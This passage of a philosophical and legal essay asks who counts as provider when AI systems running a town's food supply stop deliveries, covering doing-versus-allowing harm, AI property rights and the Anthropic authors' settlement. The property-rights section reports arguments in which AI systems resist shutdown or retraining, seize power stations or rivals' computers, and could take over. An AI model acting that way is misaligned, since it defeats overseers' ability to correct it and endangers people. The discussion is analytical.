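Courts and lawmakers have already had to decide who is responsible for what an automated system does, mostly in disputes about money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible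 for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

A company that blamed its systems for cutting off the town could expect a similar response. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it concerns who must pay for a mistake. A company can owe compensation for what its machine did without having ordered or wanted it, much as the donor might have to repay people her accountant cheated.

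The more general rule in the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations template for national legislation, lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. In the town, that would normally be the company running the farms, even if another company had developed the models.

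The Model Law also offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions by automated systems. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This gives owners some protection when their systems depart from instructions. But the rule applies only between parties to a contract, so it would not help the company against hungry residents who had never signed one.

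The EU's AI Act defines "provider" differently, as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. This definition determines who must meet certain legal duties. Those who use AI systems in their work are called "deployers". The developer of the models that drive the town's lorries could therefore be a provider under the Act without having supplied the town with food. The company that owned the farms and fed the town might be only a deployer, although it would have the better claim to be the provider in McMahan's sense.

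## The driverless car with no passengers: machines without interests as providers

People who withdraw their help usually get something back. When Bob drives off in his own car, he gets a way to the hospital, and a doctor who turns off a respirator frees it for another patient. It is less clear what the AI systems on the town's farms would get back by stopping, because they may have no interests that the land and power could serve. Philosophers have examined a small version of this problem in work on driverless cars.

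In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard asks whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm works the same way for driverless cars as for people. The title refers to a puzzle in which someone can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That person decides what happens at the critical moment, but nobody does in a driverless car, although people designed the car, own it and told it where to go.

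Woollard argues that constraints against doing harm protect victims, while permissions to allow harm protect agents from having to make their bodies and belongings available for others' use. In the hillside case, the constraint protects Victor and the permission protects Bob. If a machine takes Bob's place, Victor still has a body to protect, but the machine may have nothing of its own, so the constraint could still apply without the permission.

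### The pedestrian in the narrow road

In Woollard's case Hospital Driverless Car, a car is taking a passenger to hospital on a road too narrow for it to swerve, and an innocent pedestrian is stuck ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die because of the delay. If it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, as a human trolley driver would have to, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm.

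In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls a similar case that Frances Kamm imagined in 1996, a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to choose its priorities in advance. They could program it either always or never to rush dying patients to hospital when that meant hitting pedestrians. A vehicle that only minimised deaths would have no reason to stop in Woollard's case, since one person dies either way, and it would drive on if it had two patients on board.

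Lightning can kill people without violating their rights, so it isn't obvious why the pedestrian should have any protection against a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argued in 2020 that machines, like people, can violate a victim's moral status, so reasons for the constraint that rest on that status arguably apply to both. Reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines, which have no subjective experiences. Samuel Scheffler, for example, defends the distinction by arguing that people need it to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. If that were its only basis, the car itself would be under no constraint, and the pedestrian would have to rely on the constraints that apply to its designers.

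Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, argue that agents act for reasons, that acting for a reason requires an attitude such as a belief or desire, and that such attitudes require consciousness, which machines will lack for at least the near future. On this view, a driverless car is closer to an earthquake than to a driver. Nobody can blame it, and only the results of its behaviour can be good or bad, so the world would go best if such machines produced the best results. But the philosophers do not conclude that engineers should build them that way. They find it hard to see how building a machine that will kill someone is less wrong than killing that person oneself, though they make exceptions for some kinds of uncertainty.

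The philosopher Christian List is more willing to call machines agents. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) compares them with companies, which can judge right and wrong through bodies such as ethics committees and act on those judgements. A machine could bear responsibility if it made such judgements and responded to them, had the information it needed, and controlled its choices. In 2021 List saw a big gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent, but no reason in principle why a machine could not become one.

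Suppose the town's network sends machines into people's kitchens to take their food. On List's view, the network itself might break the constraint, whereas on the view of Talbot and colleagues, the people who built it to do this would break it. Woollard points out that Talbot and colleagues concentrate on deliberate programming, so it is less clear what they would say if the designers had only failed to rule this behaviour out. Such a failure is probably the more likely cause with AI systems that learn much of their behaviour from examples.

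### Doing harm through a machine

The designers or owners might still do harm through the network, even if they did nothing at the time. Quinn took this view of Rescue III, his case of someone who could stop a train but deliberately doesn't. As Woollard reads him, people do harm through an object when they control it and intend its harmful action.

Woollard accepts the idea but thinks Quinn has the conditions wrong. In her example, Rolling Log, a log is rolling towards my enemy. I could stop it with a stone, but I want him hurt, so I do nothing. I have both the control and the intention, yet I only allow the log to hit him. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when the car skids towards a pedestrian has no such intention but still does harm. Woollard explains this by saying that people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

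Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. Woollard thinks people may need a convention for who, if anyone, counts as doing what the car does. They might choose a human being or treat the car itself as an agent, even if it isn't one. She does not think this would make the constraint a pretence, because the rule for ordinary cars may also rest partly on convention, yet drivers really do harm with them. A right against rain clouds would either be meaningless or oblige other people to keep us dry, but a constraint on machines has neither problem.

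In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) suggests how to identify the human responsible for what a machine does. A driverless car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but people set those goals and can stop the car or change its software. Nyholm compares the car to a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The parent and child are acting together, even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank in the same way, the adult is responsible.

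To decide which people are responsible for a machine, Nyholm would ask who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, who understands how it works, and who owns it. By these criteria, both the company that runs the town's farms and the developer that updates the models would probably be responsible. Unlike the cars Nyholm had in mind, the town's AI systems could presumably explain their reasons if asked, but that would not change who had set their aims. However, Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, and accepts that there may be genuine gaps in responsibility where they cannot. There could be such a gap if the town's AI systems stopped supplying food and would not take orders.

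On Woollard's test, treating the systems as an extension of the company would change the stoppage from doing harm to merely allowing it, even though the convention is meant to hold the company responsible for its machines. If the systems are treated as separate and stop the lorries against the company's orders, they do harm, because they take away food the company had set aside for the residents. But if their conduct counts as the company's own, the company has withdrawn its own food and merely allows the hunger. How much this helps the company depends on whether classing the stoppage as allowing harm brings any real permission to stop.

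### The skidding motorcycle

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the crowd. Keeling uses the case against three researchers who call avoiding harm the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this would be too demanding and concludes that it must also matter whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

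Woollard agrees that more than the amount of harm matters, but questions whether the requirement would be too demanding if the car were empty. She sets aside whether ramming the motorcyclist would be permissible, since that concerns the motorcyclist's protection. Even if it were permissible, it would be too much to require of a human driver. But an empty car has no body that belongs to it in the way a driver's body belongs to the driver.

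She draws here on List's view of rights. Machines without conscious experience do not matter for their own sake, so they can have only derivative rights, as a university does. They have whatever rights would best serve the interests of those who do matter for their own sake. It is hard to see how giving an empty car the right to stand by while people die would serve those interests.

The requirement need not burden the programmers either. They already have to decide how the car will respond to a skidding motorcycle, and programming it to intervene is not in principle more work than programming it not to. Woollard accepts that the requirement would be too demanding if the programmers risked blame for an unjust killing, or if they could not make the car intervene without making it behave badly in other situations. Otherwise, she thinks society could require driverless cars to minimise traffic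 deaths whenever possible as a condition of being allowed on the road.

The case is simpler without the motorcyclist's death. Suppose Bob is safe at home, and his empty driverless car could stop the boulder rolling towards Victor. Bob was allowed to keep his car out of the boulder's path when he needed it to reach the hospital, but now he would lose only the car, and could reasonably ask for compensation. Losing the car seems a poor reason to program it to drive past.

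If a rule required a car with a passenger to put itself in the way of a crash, the car would carry the passenger's body into danger. It would be misleading to say that the rule required a sacrifice from the passenger, who would not have to do anything. Woollard thinks the usual permission to refuse help then becomes a constraint against harming people by using the thing that contains them.

### A provider with nothing to lose

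Suppose the town's AI systems have no interests, act on nobody's orders, and count as the provider because they do all the work. If they stop sending food, this counts as allowing harm under McMahan's test. That classification would matter a great deal for a human farmer, whose permission to stop protects the farmer's body and belongings. It may matter very little for the systems, because they give up nothing of their own by continuing. This verdict and the others on the town here are inferences from Woollard's work on cars.

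Foot and Quinn could object that the distinction depends on the victim's rights. They hold that rights to aid are weaker than rights against interference, so the residents' right to food might be just as weak when a machine withholds it. But Quinn defended this ranking by arguing that people's bodies would otherwise belong to the community, and requiring a machine to keep driving lorries gives the community no claim to anyone's body.

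The residents' right to food would still be weaker than other people's rights against harm, so the network could not raid a neighbouring town's kitchens to feed them. But there is no reason to treat their right as weaker than the network's claim to stop feeding them, because a network without interests has no such claim for its own sake.

List's view does leave room for a derivative right, one based on people's interests. People might benefit if a food network had a right to refuse orders to deliver contaminated grain or to hand over food promised to another town. Such a right might hold even when breaking it would help somebody, since a right that lapsed whenever it was inconvenient would be of little use. But its purpose would limit how far it extended, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would cover cutting off 10,000 people who had no other supplier, unless the network was itself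 dangerous.

This argument would be much weaker if the systems had interests, or if they could own what they produced.

### Requiring machines to keep supplying

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard concludes that the answer for driverless cars may depend on decisions people have not yet made, including how to understand the cars' agency and what burdens owners and manufacturers must accept in return for using the roads. Woollard says that there must be some constraint against such cars doing harm, but that its precise form is still unsettled.

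A society might therefore try to settle the town's case with a law that allows AI systems to run a food supply only if their designers built them to keep delivering. Stopping would then break a duty, but it would not necessarily count as doing harm. Parents who break their duty to feed a child, for example, still only allow the child to starve. The law could change that classification by making part of every harvest the residents' property, so that anyone who diverted it would be taking it from them.

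The content of the duty would also matter. Woollard suggests that society could require cars to minimise deaths. A food network with the same instruction might abandon the town during a shortage to feed a larger one. If it were instructed to do as much good as possible, it might give the land to the millions of virtual beings that Duvenaud described. To be sure of their food, the residents would need a rule that protected them in particular, much as the constraint protects the pedestrian even when the car has two patients on board.

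Woollard rejects some conventions because they would have bad consequences, and others because they would stretch the ideas of action and agency too far. She calls an ethics that let driverless cars crush innocent pedestrians "utterly implausible", and presumably it would remain so even if a parliament voted for it. A rule that let the owners of a vast economy starve a town for a trivial gain seems no more plausible.

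The people who make the rules may also favour themselves. Nyholm reports surveys showing that people want their own driverless cars always to save the person inside, but other people's cars to minimise harm overall. The owners of a food network might want a similar exception, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that no longer need workers to use their wealth to influence the law. The residents would be more likely to get a fair rule before they depended on the network than after the lorries had stopped.

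Even a fair rule would not feed anyone if the systems ignored it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives can bear responsibility for what it does, backed where necessary by assets or insurance. This would help after a lorry crash, but an insurance payment would not much help people who have nowhere to buy food. Nyholm says we must build machines that people can control and update, or at least stop. For a food supply, people also need to be able to keep deliveries going, if necessary without the AI systems that normally run them.

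### What the owners may still refuse

A network without interests loses nothing by feeding the town, but its owners may lose a lot. Woollard thinks permissions to withhold property are much weaker than permissions to withhold one's body, and depend more on a society's conventions about ownership. Weaker permissions can still justify some refusals, so whether the owners may refuse depends partly on how much they would lose.

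Suppose, as before, that feeding the town costs the owner 90,000 credits a day in lost earnings. If the owner's businesses earn nine million a day, this is 1% of the total, and the owner could hardly justify refusing. If they earn only 100,000, it is 90%, and the owner could fairly ask taxpayers to share the cost, or ask to hand the farms over to someone else. It would still be wrong to stop the lorries before either could happen.

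What the owner agreed to also matters. A company that built the network under a law requiring continued supply has little ground to complain when the law applies. A company that built it under different rules would have a better case for compensation, but not for letting people go hungry while a court decided the amount.

The stronger permission to withhold one's body could apply again if people still had to do some of the work. Suppose 20 technicians repair the machines by hand. A law that forced them to continue would put their bodies at the town's service, so they should normally be free to resign. The company might still have to find replacements and pay them well.

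Suppose the owners were a few dozen families who also ate from the farms, and a bad harvest left too little for everyone. They would be somewhat like passengers in the driverless car, because sending all the food to the town would endanger their lives. They could keep enough to live on, just as Bob may drive to the hospital in his own car even though Victor needs it as a shield. The same argument would not justify turning the rest of the fields into a data centre.

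## The proposal to let AI systems own property: AI systems as providers in their own right

In every version of the town so far, people or a company have owned the farms. Some writers want the law to let AI systems own property. A network that owned its farms could claim that the food it withheld was its own, as McMahan's donor can when she stops her gift to the village.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a detailed proposal of this kind in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They want capable AI systems to have three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them. A system would not have to be conscious or matter morally to have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people by giving AI systems with goals of their own a reason to trade with humans instead of fighting them.

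### The game behind the proposal

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system currently belongs to its maker, who may switch it off or retrain it. A system whose aims differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting a system down. Each cell below gives the AI systems' payoff, then people's.

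| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

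A right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. People would still make the systems work for them but would treat them less harshly. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the systems would then get 1,500 and people 3,500, so the systems would do better by obeying than by fighting. But the systems must get more than 1,000 to obey, and people must get more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. People would also be tempted to take the right back whenever it became burdensome.

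Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. If courts enforce the contract, each side gains 3 when both keep to it and only 2 when one breaks it. These gains are small compared with 5,000, but trade can go on indefinitely, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking.

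This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would, in general, simply mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one, an endless series of exchanges is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. For a system that traded once a day, this means valuing a gain a year away at more than about 80% of the same gain now. A less patient system would still do better by attacking. Larger gains from trade would relax the condition, and the numbers are only illustrative, but the argument needs patience as well as contracts.

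The proposal also depends on trust, because even with repeated trade, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They also cite a trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That result is encouraging, but it concerns people who have something to offer each other, which may not always be true of people and AI systems.

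### Living on what people own

People could have something to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein's example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

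The argument fails if AI systems run short of something people need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". A system that stopped sending food it owned might be letting people starve, but one that seized their power stations would be taking what was theirs, which on Woollard's account is doing harm. The town is vulnerable in either case, because growing its food takes land and power that the systems may want.

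In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi does not assume that AI systems will want human workers. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He imagines people living entirely on what they own, such as land and shares, while AI systems do the work. The systems would leave human property alone because their own property would depend on the same rules.

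Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth he estimates at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take this wealth, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, host Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work, and that AI systems could cut off only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that each generation of AI systems will expect better ones to replace it, so a system that hopes to keep its savings afterwards has good reason to oppose the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat".

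This reply works only if AI systems care what happens to them once they are obsolete and can't easily unite against everyone else. Filan suggested that the strongest systems might seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought the weaker ones could make this less worthwhile by destroying the computers first. Even with his proposal, Assadi told AXRP, he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10%, and perhaps twice as high without it.

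### An AI majority

The fear of being next protects a weaker group better against losing all its property than against losing some of it. Assadi accepts that taking part of such a group's property can be economically rational, even when it is unjust. His example is Thomas Jefferson's plan to press Native Americans to take up modern farming on a fraction of their land, so that the United States could have the rest.

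Losing part of their rent could be enough to starve the town's residents. Suppose each resident receives ten credits a day in rent, and a day's food costs six. A tax of half the rent would leave five. The residents could no longer afford enough food, even though nobody had abolished property and owners of larger estates might hardly notice the tax.

If AI systems could vote and outnumbered people a thousand to one, they could pass such a tax lawfully. The simplest way to prevent this is not to give them votes. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about political rights, but they point out that immigrants without citizenship and foreign companies often hold property securely without such rights. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

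Denying AI systems the vote would not keep them out of politics, since wealth can buy influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law barring AI systems from investing in political influence, and Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them, and redistributing the money. Both measures assume that people still control the government. They would be much easier to pass before AI systems own most of the economy, which Assadi expects to happen eventually.

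A defender of Assadi could reply that if a majority taxed people into starvation, every smaller group of AI systems would learn to fear the same treatment. Pensioners are protected in a similar way, because most of the workers who could vote to take their savings expect to retire. But workers also have parents, and many would refuse even if they never expected to grow old. Assadi thinks AI systems will probably be fond of people too, at least at first, but he does not want his argument to rely on that.

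### The network as a donor

Suppose the network owns the town's fields, lorries and power supply, and nobody owns the network. The conclusions below about the town are inferences, because neither Salib and Goldstein nor Assadi asks whether stopping a supply causes harm or only allows it.

If the network stops sending food, it merely allows people to go hungry by both McMahan's test and Woollard's, because the worker is now also the owner.

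This result is awkward for a proposal meant to keep people safe. On Woollard's test, AI systems that cut off the town while the company owned the food would have done harm. Once the law gives them the farms, the same decision would only allow harm, so weaker reasons might be enough to justify it, even though the residents would be just as hungry.

How much weaker those reasons could be depends on why the network has property. Salib and Goldstein would give it property to keep people safe, whether or not it has interests. Its ownership would then be a derivative right in List's sense, one that exists to serve others. Because people would have created this right to protect themselves, it would be a weak justification for starving them.

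Still, the property right must have some force. If people could take whatever the network earned, it would have no reason to trade, and the argument for the proposal would fail. The network must be free to refuse most requests, including many that would do people some good, but this doesn't mean it must be free to refuse all of them. A water company, for example, can own its pipes without being free to cut off a town.

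### Where the farms came from

Salib and Goldstein note that people own all the computers at the start, so an AI system's first property has to come from people. If the network worked for the company, saved its wages and bought the fields at a fair price, its claim to them is as good as most people's claim to their property. If it tricked the company into signing the fields over, the fields were never its own, and it can't describe stopping the supply as withdrawing its own gift.

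A low price for the fields may also mean that the network has already been paid for the food. Suppose the fields are worth 100 million credits, but the company sells them to the network for 40 million on condition that it feeds the town for 30 years. The 60 million discount is in effect payment for the food. If the network stops after five years, it is more like a shopkeeper who keeps both the customer's money and the goods than a donor who changes her mind. On Woollard's account, the network would plausibly be doing harm, since the company had paid for the food and set it aside for the residents.

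The law could also attach conditions to property rights. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to lose money or freedoms if they break certain duties, such as a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They think rights have to come before such duties, because a system that owns nothing and expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. The duties they suggest are meant to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful, and none requires a system to feed anyone. A legislature could add one that does, and the network would have little ground to object if it had accepted the farms on those terms.

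### Whether a system designed to be generous gives anything

A developer might not need conditions if it could build a network that wanted to feed people. Assadi expects developers to do something similar for their own benefit. If AI systems could demand wages, companies would lose money on them unless they trained systems that chose to repay their training costs. He told AXRP it would be "pretty easy" to train a model that willingly handed over its wages. Filan answered that if developers could do that, property rights would matter much less, because developers could make AI systems do what people wanted. Assadi agreed, if it were guaranteed to last, but he expects AI systems' values to drift over the generations.

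It is doubtful whether such a system gives its wages away in the ordinary sense. A developer that trains a system to want to hand over its wages looks more like a hypnotist who makes a client want to pay double than like a parent who raises a generous child. People still give a grown-up child the credit for a gift, but parents can't choose a child's wishes exactly, and few of them try to shape those wishes with a share of the child's income in mind.

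McMahan's test, however, doesn't require the network to be generous. In Impoverished Village, the donor counts as the provider although she never meant to help anyone. If the network owns the food, it can be the provider even if somebody else designed its wish to supply that food.

The design matters more if somebody changes it. Suppose the developer retrains the network so that it no longer cares about the town, and the lorries stop. The developer has behaved like someone who drugs the donor until she phones the bank, even though the network seems to be withdrawing its own aid. The developer has cut off help that another party was providing, which counts as doing harm on McMahan's test. If the developer had owned the network and the farms, the same retraining would have withdrawn the developer's own supply, and so would merely have allowed the hunger. Letting the network own itself therefore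 gives the residents some protection against the developer, but none if the network stops caring about them on its own.

### Persons whom somebody made

Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires a change in the law. Even without that change, a developer's moral claim to own AI systems would be weak if the systems were persons. The most natural basis for the claim is that the developer made them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that someone who makes a thing using materials they are entitled to is entitled to the thing.

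Susan Moller Okin applied Nozick's rule to childbirth in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). A pregnant woman makes a child out of her own body, food she has acquired and sperm that somebody has freely given her, so by this rule she owns the child. Since everyone has a mother, everyone would begin life as somebody else's property. But Nozick's theory depends on people owning themselves, so Okin concluded that the theory must be wrong.

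John Locke had tried to avoid the problem by saying that parents don't really make their children, because they neither understand nor control how a child forms. Nozick found this unconvincing, since by the same reasoning people who plant and water a seed would not own the tree. Locke's answer would not help AI developers either, because they set up the training of a large model but don't fully understand what it produces.

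A better reply to Okin is that making something gives a person ownership of it only if the thing is not itself a person. Under this rule, the gardener can own the tree without the mother owning the child. But a developer that relies on this reply has to show that its network isn't a person. The cost of building the network is no evidence either way, since raising a child is also expensive and parents don't own their grown-up children's wages.

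If the developer doesn't own the network, it can't claim the harvest merely because it made the harvester. It could have other claims, for example if it still owned the machines the network used. Windfall Trust suggests that developers might receive a share of what their creations earn, and Assadi mentions a similar compromise in which the company holds some of the equity in an AI system. The reason for such a share is practical, since companies might not build the systems without it. The developer would then be a provider only of its share. If it was entitled to a tenth of the town's 20 tonnes and gave that to the residents, it could withdraw those two tonnes but would have no say over the other 18.

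Personhood would also strengthen the network's freedom to stop. If the network were a person, making it work forever would be slavery, whereas a machine without interests loses nothing by driving lorries forever. The residents would have no more right to force the network to farm for them than to force the technicians who repair its machines to work. Its claim to the fields would be weaker than its claim to stop working, so it might be free to stop farming but still have to let somebody else use the land.

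Digital minds could also compete with the residents for food and power without wronging them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds might benefit far more than people from the same resources, and so have stronger moral claims to them, even if nobody's rights are violated. They imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, a month's energy for the town would sustain 100,000 digital minds for a year.

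Claims of this kind rest on need or benefit, so on Woollard's account they would not make the residents' food belong to the digital minds. They could still give a network that owned the food a serious reason to stop supplying it. If stopping only allows harm, a serious reason might be enough to justify it, so ownership and need together could threaten the town more than either would alone. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend simply giving way to these claims, and warn that naively respecting digital minds' interests could be disastrous for humanity.

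### The town when the network owns itself

The residents' best protection against a network that owns itself is to own something it needs. If the network rents the fields from them, it loses the land when it leaves, and if it stays without paying, it is keeping rent it owes them. The residents would still need someone else to farm the land after the network left, and enough stored food to last until the next harvest.

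On Woollard's view, if the network also owns the fields, it would probably be wrong for it to stop overnight, as it would be for a company. A network that was a person could ask, for its own sake, to be released from the work eventually, but one without interests could ask only on behalf of others, such as the people or digital minds it would supply instead.

Suppose the network stops anyway and leaves the fields idle, and the residents climb the fence to dig up the potatoes. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the network could presumably sue them for trespass. By keeping them out, it would only be withholding its own property, like the stranger who takes his wallet back from the man who needs an operation. But unlike the stranger, who may have had other uses for his money, the network has no use for the potatoes. A court could respect its ownership by letting the residents take the potatoes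 and making them pay for what they ate.

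## The authors' settlement with Anthropic: humanity as provider through its data and labour

Humanity's claim to be the provider rests on what AI systems learned from people. Something close to a legal test of that claim began in August 2024, when the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but the court papers show that most of the payment was for something other than training AI on books.

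### What the court decided

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, often second-hand, and hired firms to cut off the bindings and scan the pages. It also asked major publishers about licences for training, but let those conversations lapse.

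Judge William Alsup's ruling of 23 June 2025 concerned fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use, because its purpose was very different from the books' and nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic destroyed. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and he ordered a trial over them.

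The authors had argued that training a model was like teaching a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them every time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". He assumed that models would produce a great many competing books, and compared this with teaching schoolchildren to write well. The comparison is doubtful, because a model can write far more books than any schoolchild. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, rejected the comparison in a case against Meta, although Meta won that case on the evidence before him.

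Alsup accepted that Anthropic valued books like the authors' for their good writing, but also that it could have trained its models on other books, or on none, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. He found nothing in Claude's answers to users that was "traceable" to the authors' works.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

The two sides agreed terms in August 2025, before trial, and the same court approved them on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each, less fees and costs. The $3,000 is four times the usual minimum of $750 in damages. In return, the copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of those works, including copying for training. They kept any claims about what its models produce, and about anything the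 company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The authors' lawyers stressed in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the deal gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

The settlement pays for pirated copies of books, regardless of what those books contributed to Claude. A book qualifies only if Anthropic downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries and its owner registered the copyright in time. The owner of a qualifying book can claim the full sum even if Anthropic never trained a model on it, but gets nothing for a book that Anthropic only bought second-hand, scanned and used to train Claude. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no model it had released commercially was trained on any part of either pirate library. If that is true, the pirated copies contributed nothing to those models, though the models may have been trained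 on copies of the same books that Anthropic had bought.

The amount per book doesn't measure contribution either. A novel that greatly improved a model's prose would earn the same as a manual that the engineers threw out. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, less fees and expenses, goes to claimants however many there are, so each claim reduces what the others receive. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works.

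Some objectors asked the court for more, including licensing schemes, the deletion of models, and credit for sources in Claude's answers. Of these, credit would have come closest to recognising authors as contributors to what Claude produces. The court replied that the requests went beyond the settlement and its available remedies.

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, welcomed the deal as a step towards acknowledging that AI companies can't "simply steal" authors' work. That is a fair reading, but compensating the authors for a wrong Anthropic did to them doesn't make them partners in what it built, just as paying for a stolen ladder doesn't give the ladder's owner a share in the house it was used to build.

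Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals filed in August challenge only the lawyers' fees. In November, the Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) told writers to expect about 70% of their money in the week of the 23rd. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that payments have begun at $2,203.56 per work, with the rest due after Anthropic makes its final deposit. For a traditionally published book, the author and publisher split this equally by default, which leaves the author about $1,100 so far. The settlement ended the case before any appeal court could review the ruling on training.

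### The case for giving everyone a share

The three authors sued over particular copies of particular books. Several economists and political writers have made a much broader claim, that people whose work or knowledge goes into a product deserve part of what it earns.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor* that technology firms treat the data people produce as free, which gives people little incentive to produce good data and distributes the gains unequally. They wanted firms to treat data at least partly as labour, and because the dominant firms benefit from free data, they looked to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to force the change. Lanier and Weyl, two of the paper's authors, also hoped that paid data work might give people an income and a sense of purpose if robots took many traditional jobs.

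If data is labour, though, the people who produce it are owed a wage, and a wage doesn't make them providers, just as a baker's assistant who has been paid doesn't own the bread. The proposal also suits the economy of 2018 better than an AI-run one, because it works only while machines need new data from people. If the systems on the town's farms could learn enough from their own harvests, nobody would pay the residents for data, and by then the residents might have no other work.

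In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argued that most of what people produce today depends on knowledge built up by earlier generations, which nobody now alive did anything to earn, so society should receive a much larger share of the wealth. Their evidence includes Robert Solow's estimate that technical change accounted for 87.5% of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. Solow's figure covers all growth not explained by added capital, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inherited knowledge. Still, a model trained on much of the written record seems an unusually clear example of a product that depends on such knowledge.

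In 2000, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, compared incomes in rich and poor countries and concluded that society's shared knowledge and institutions must produce about 90% of income in rich ones. He thought this could morally justify a 90% income tax, but suggested that a 70% tax would be enough to fund the American government and a payment to every inhabitant.

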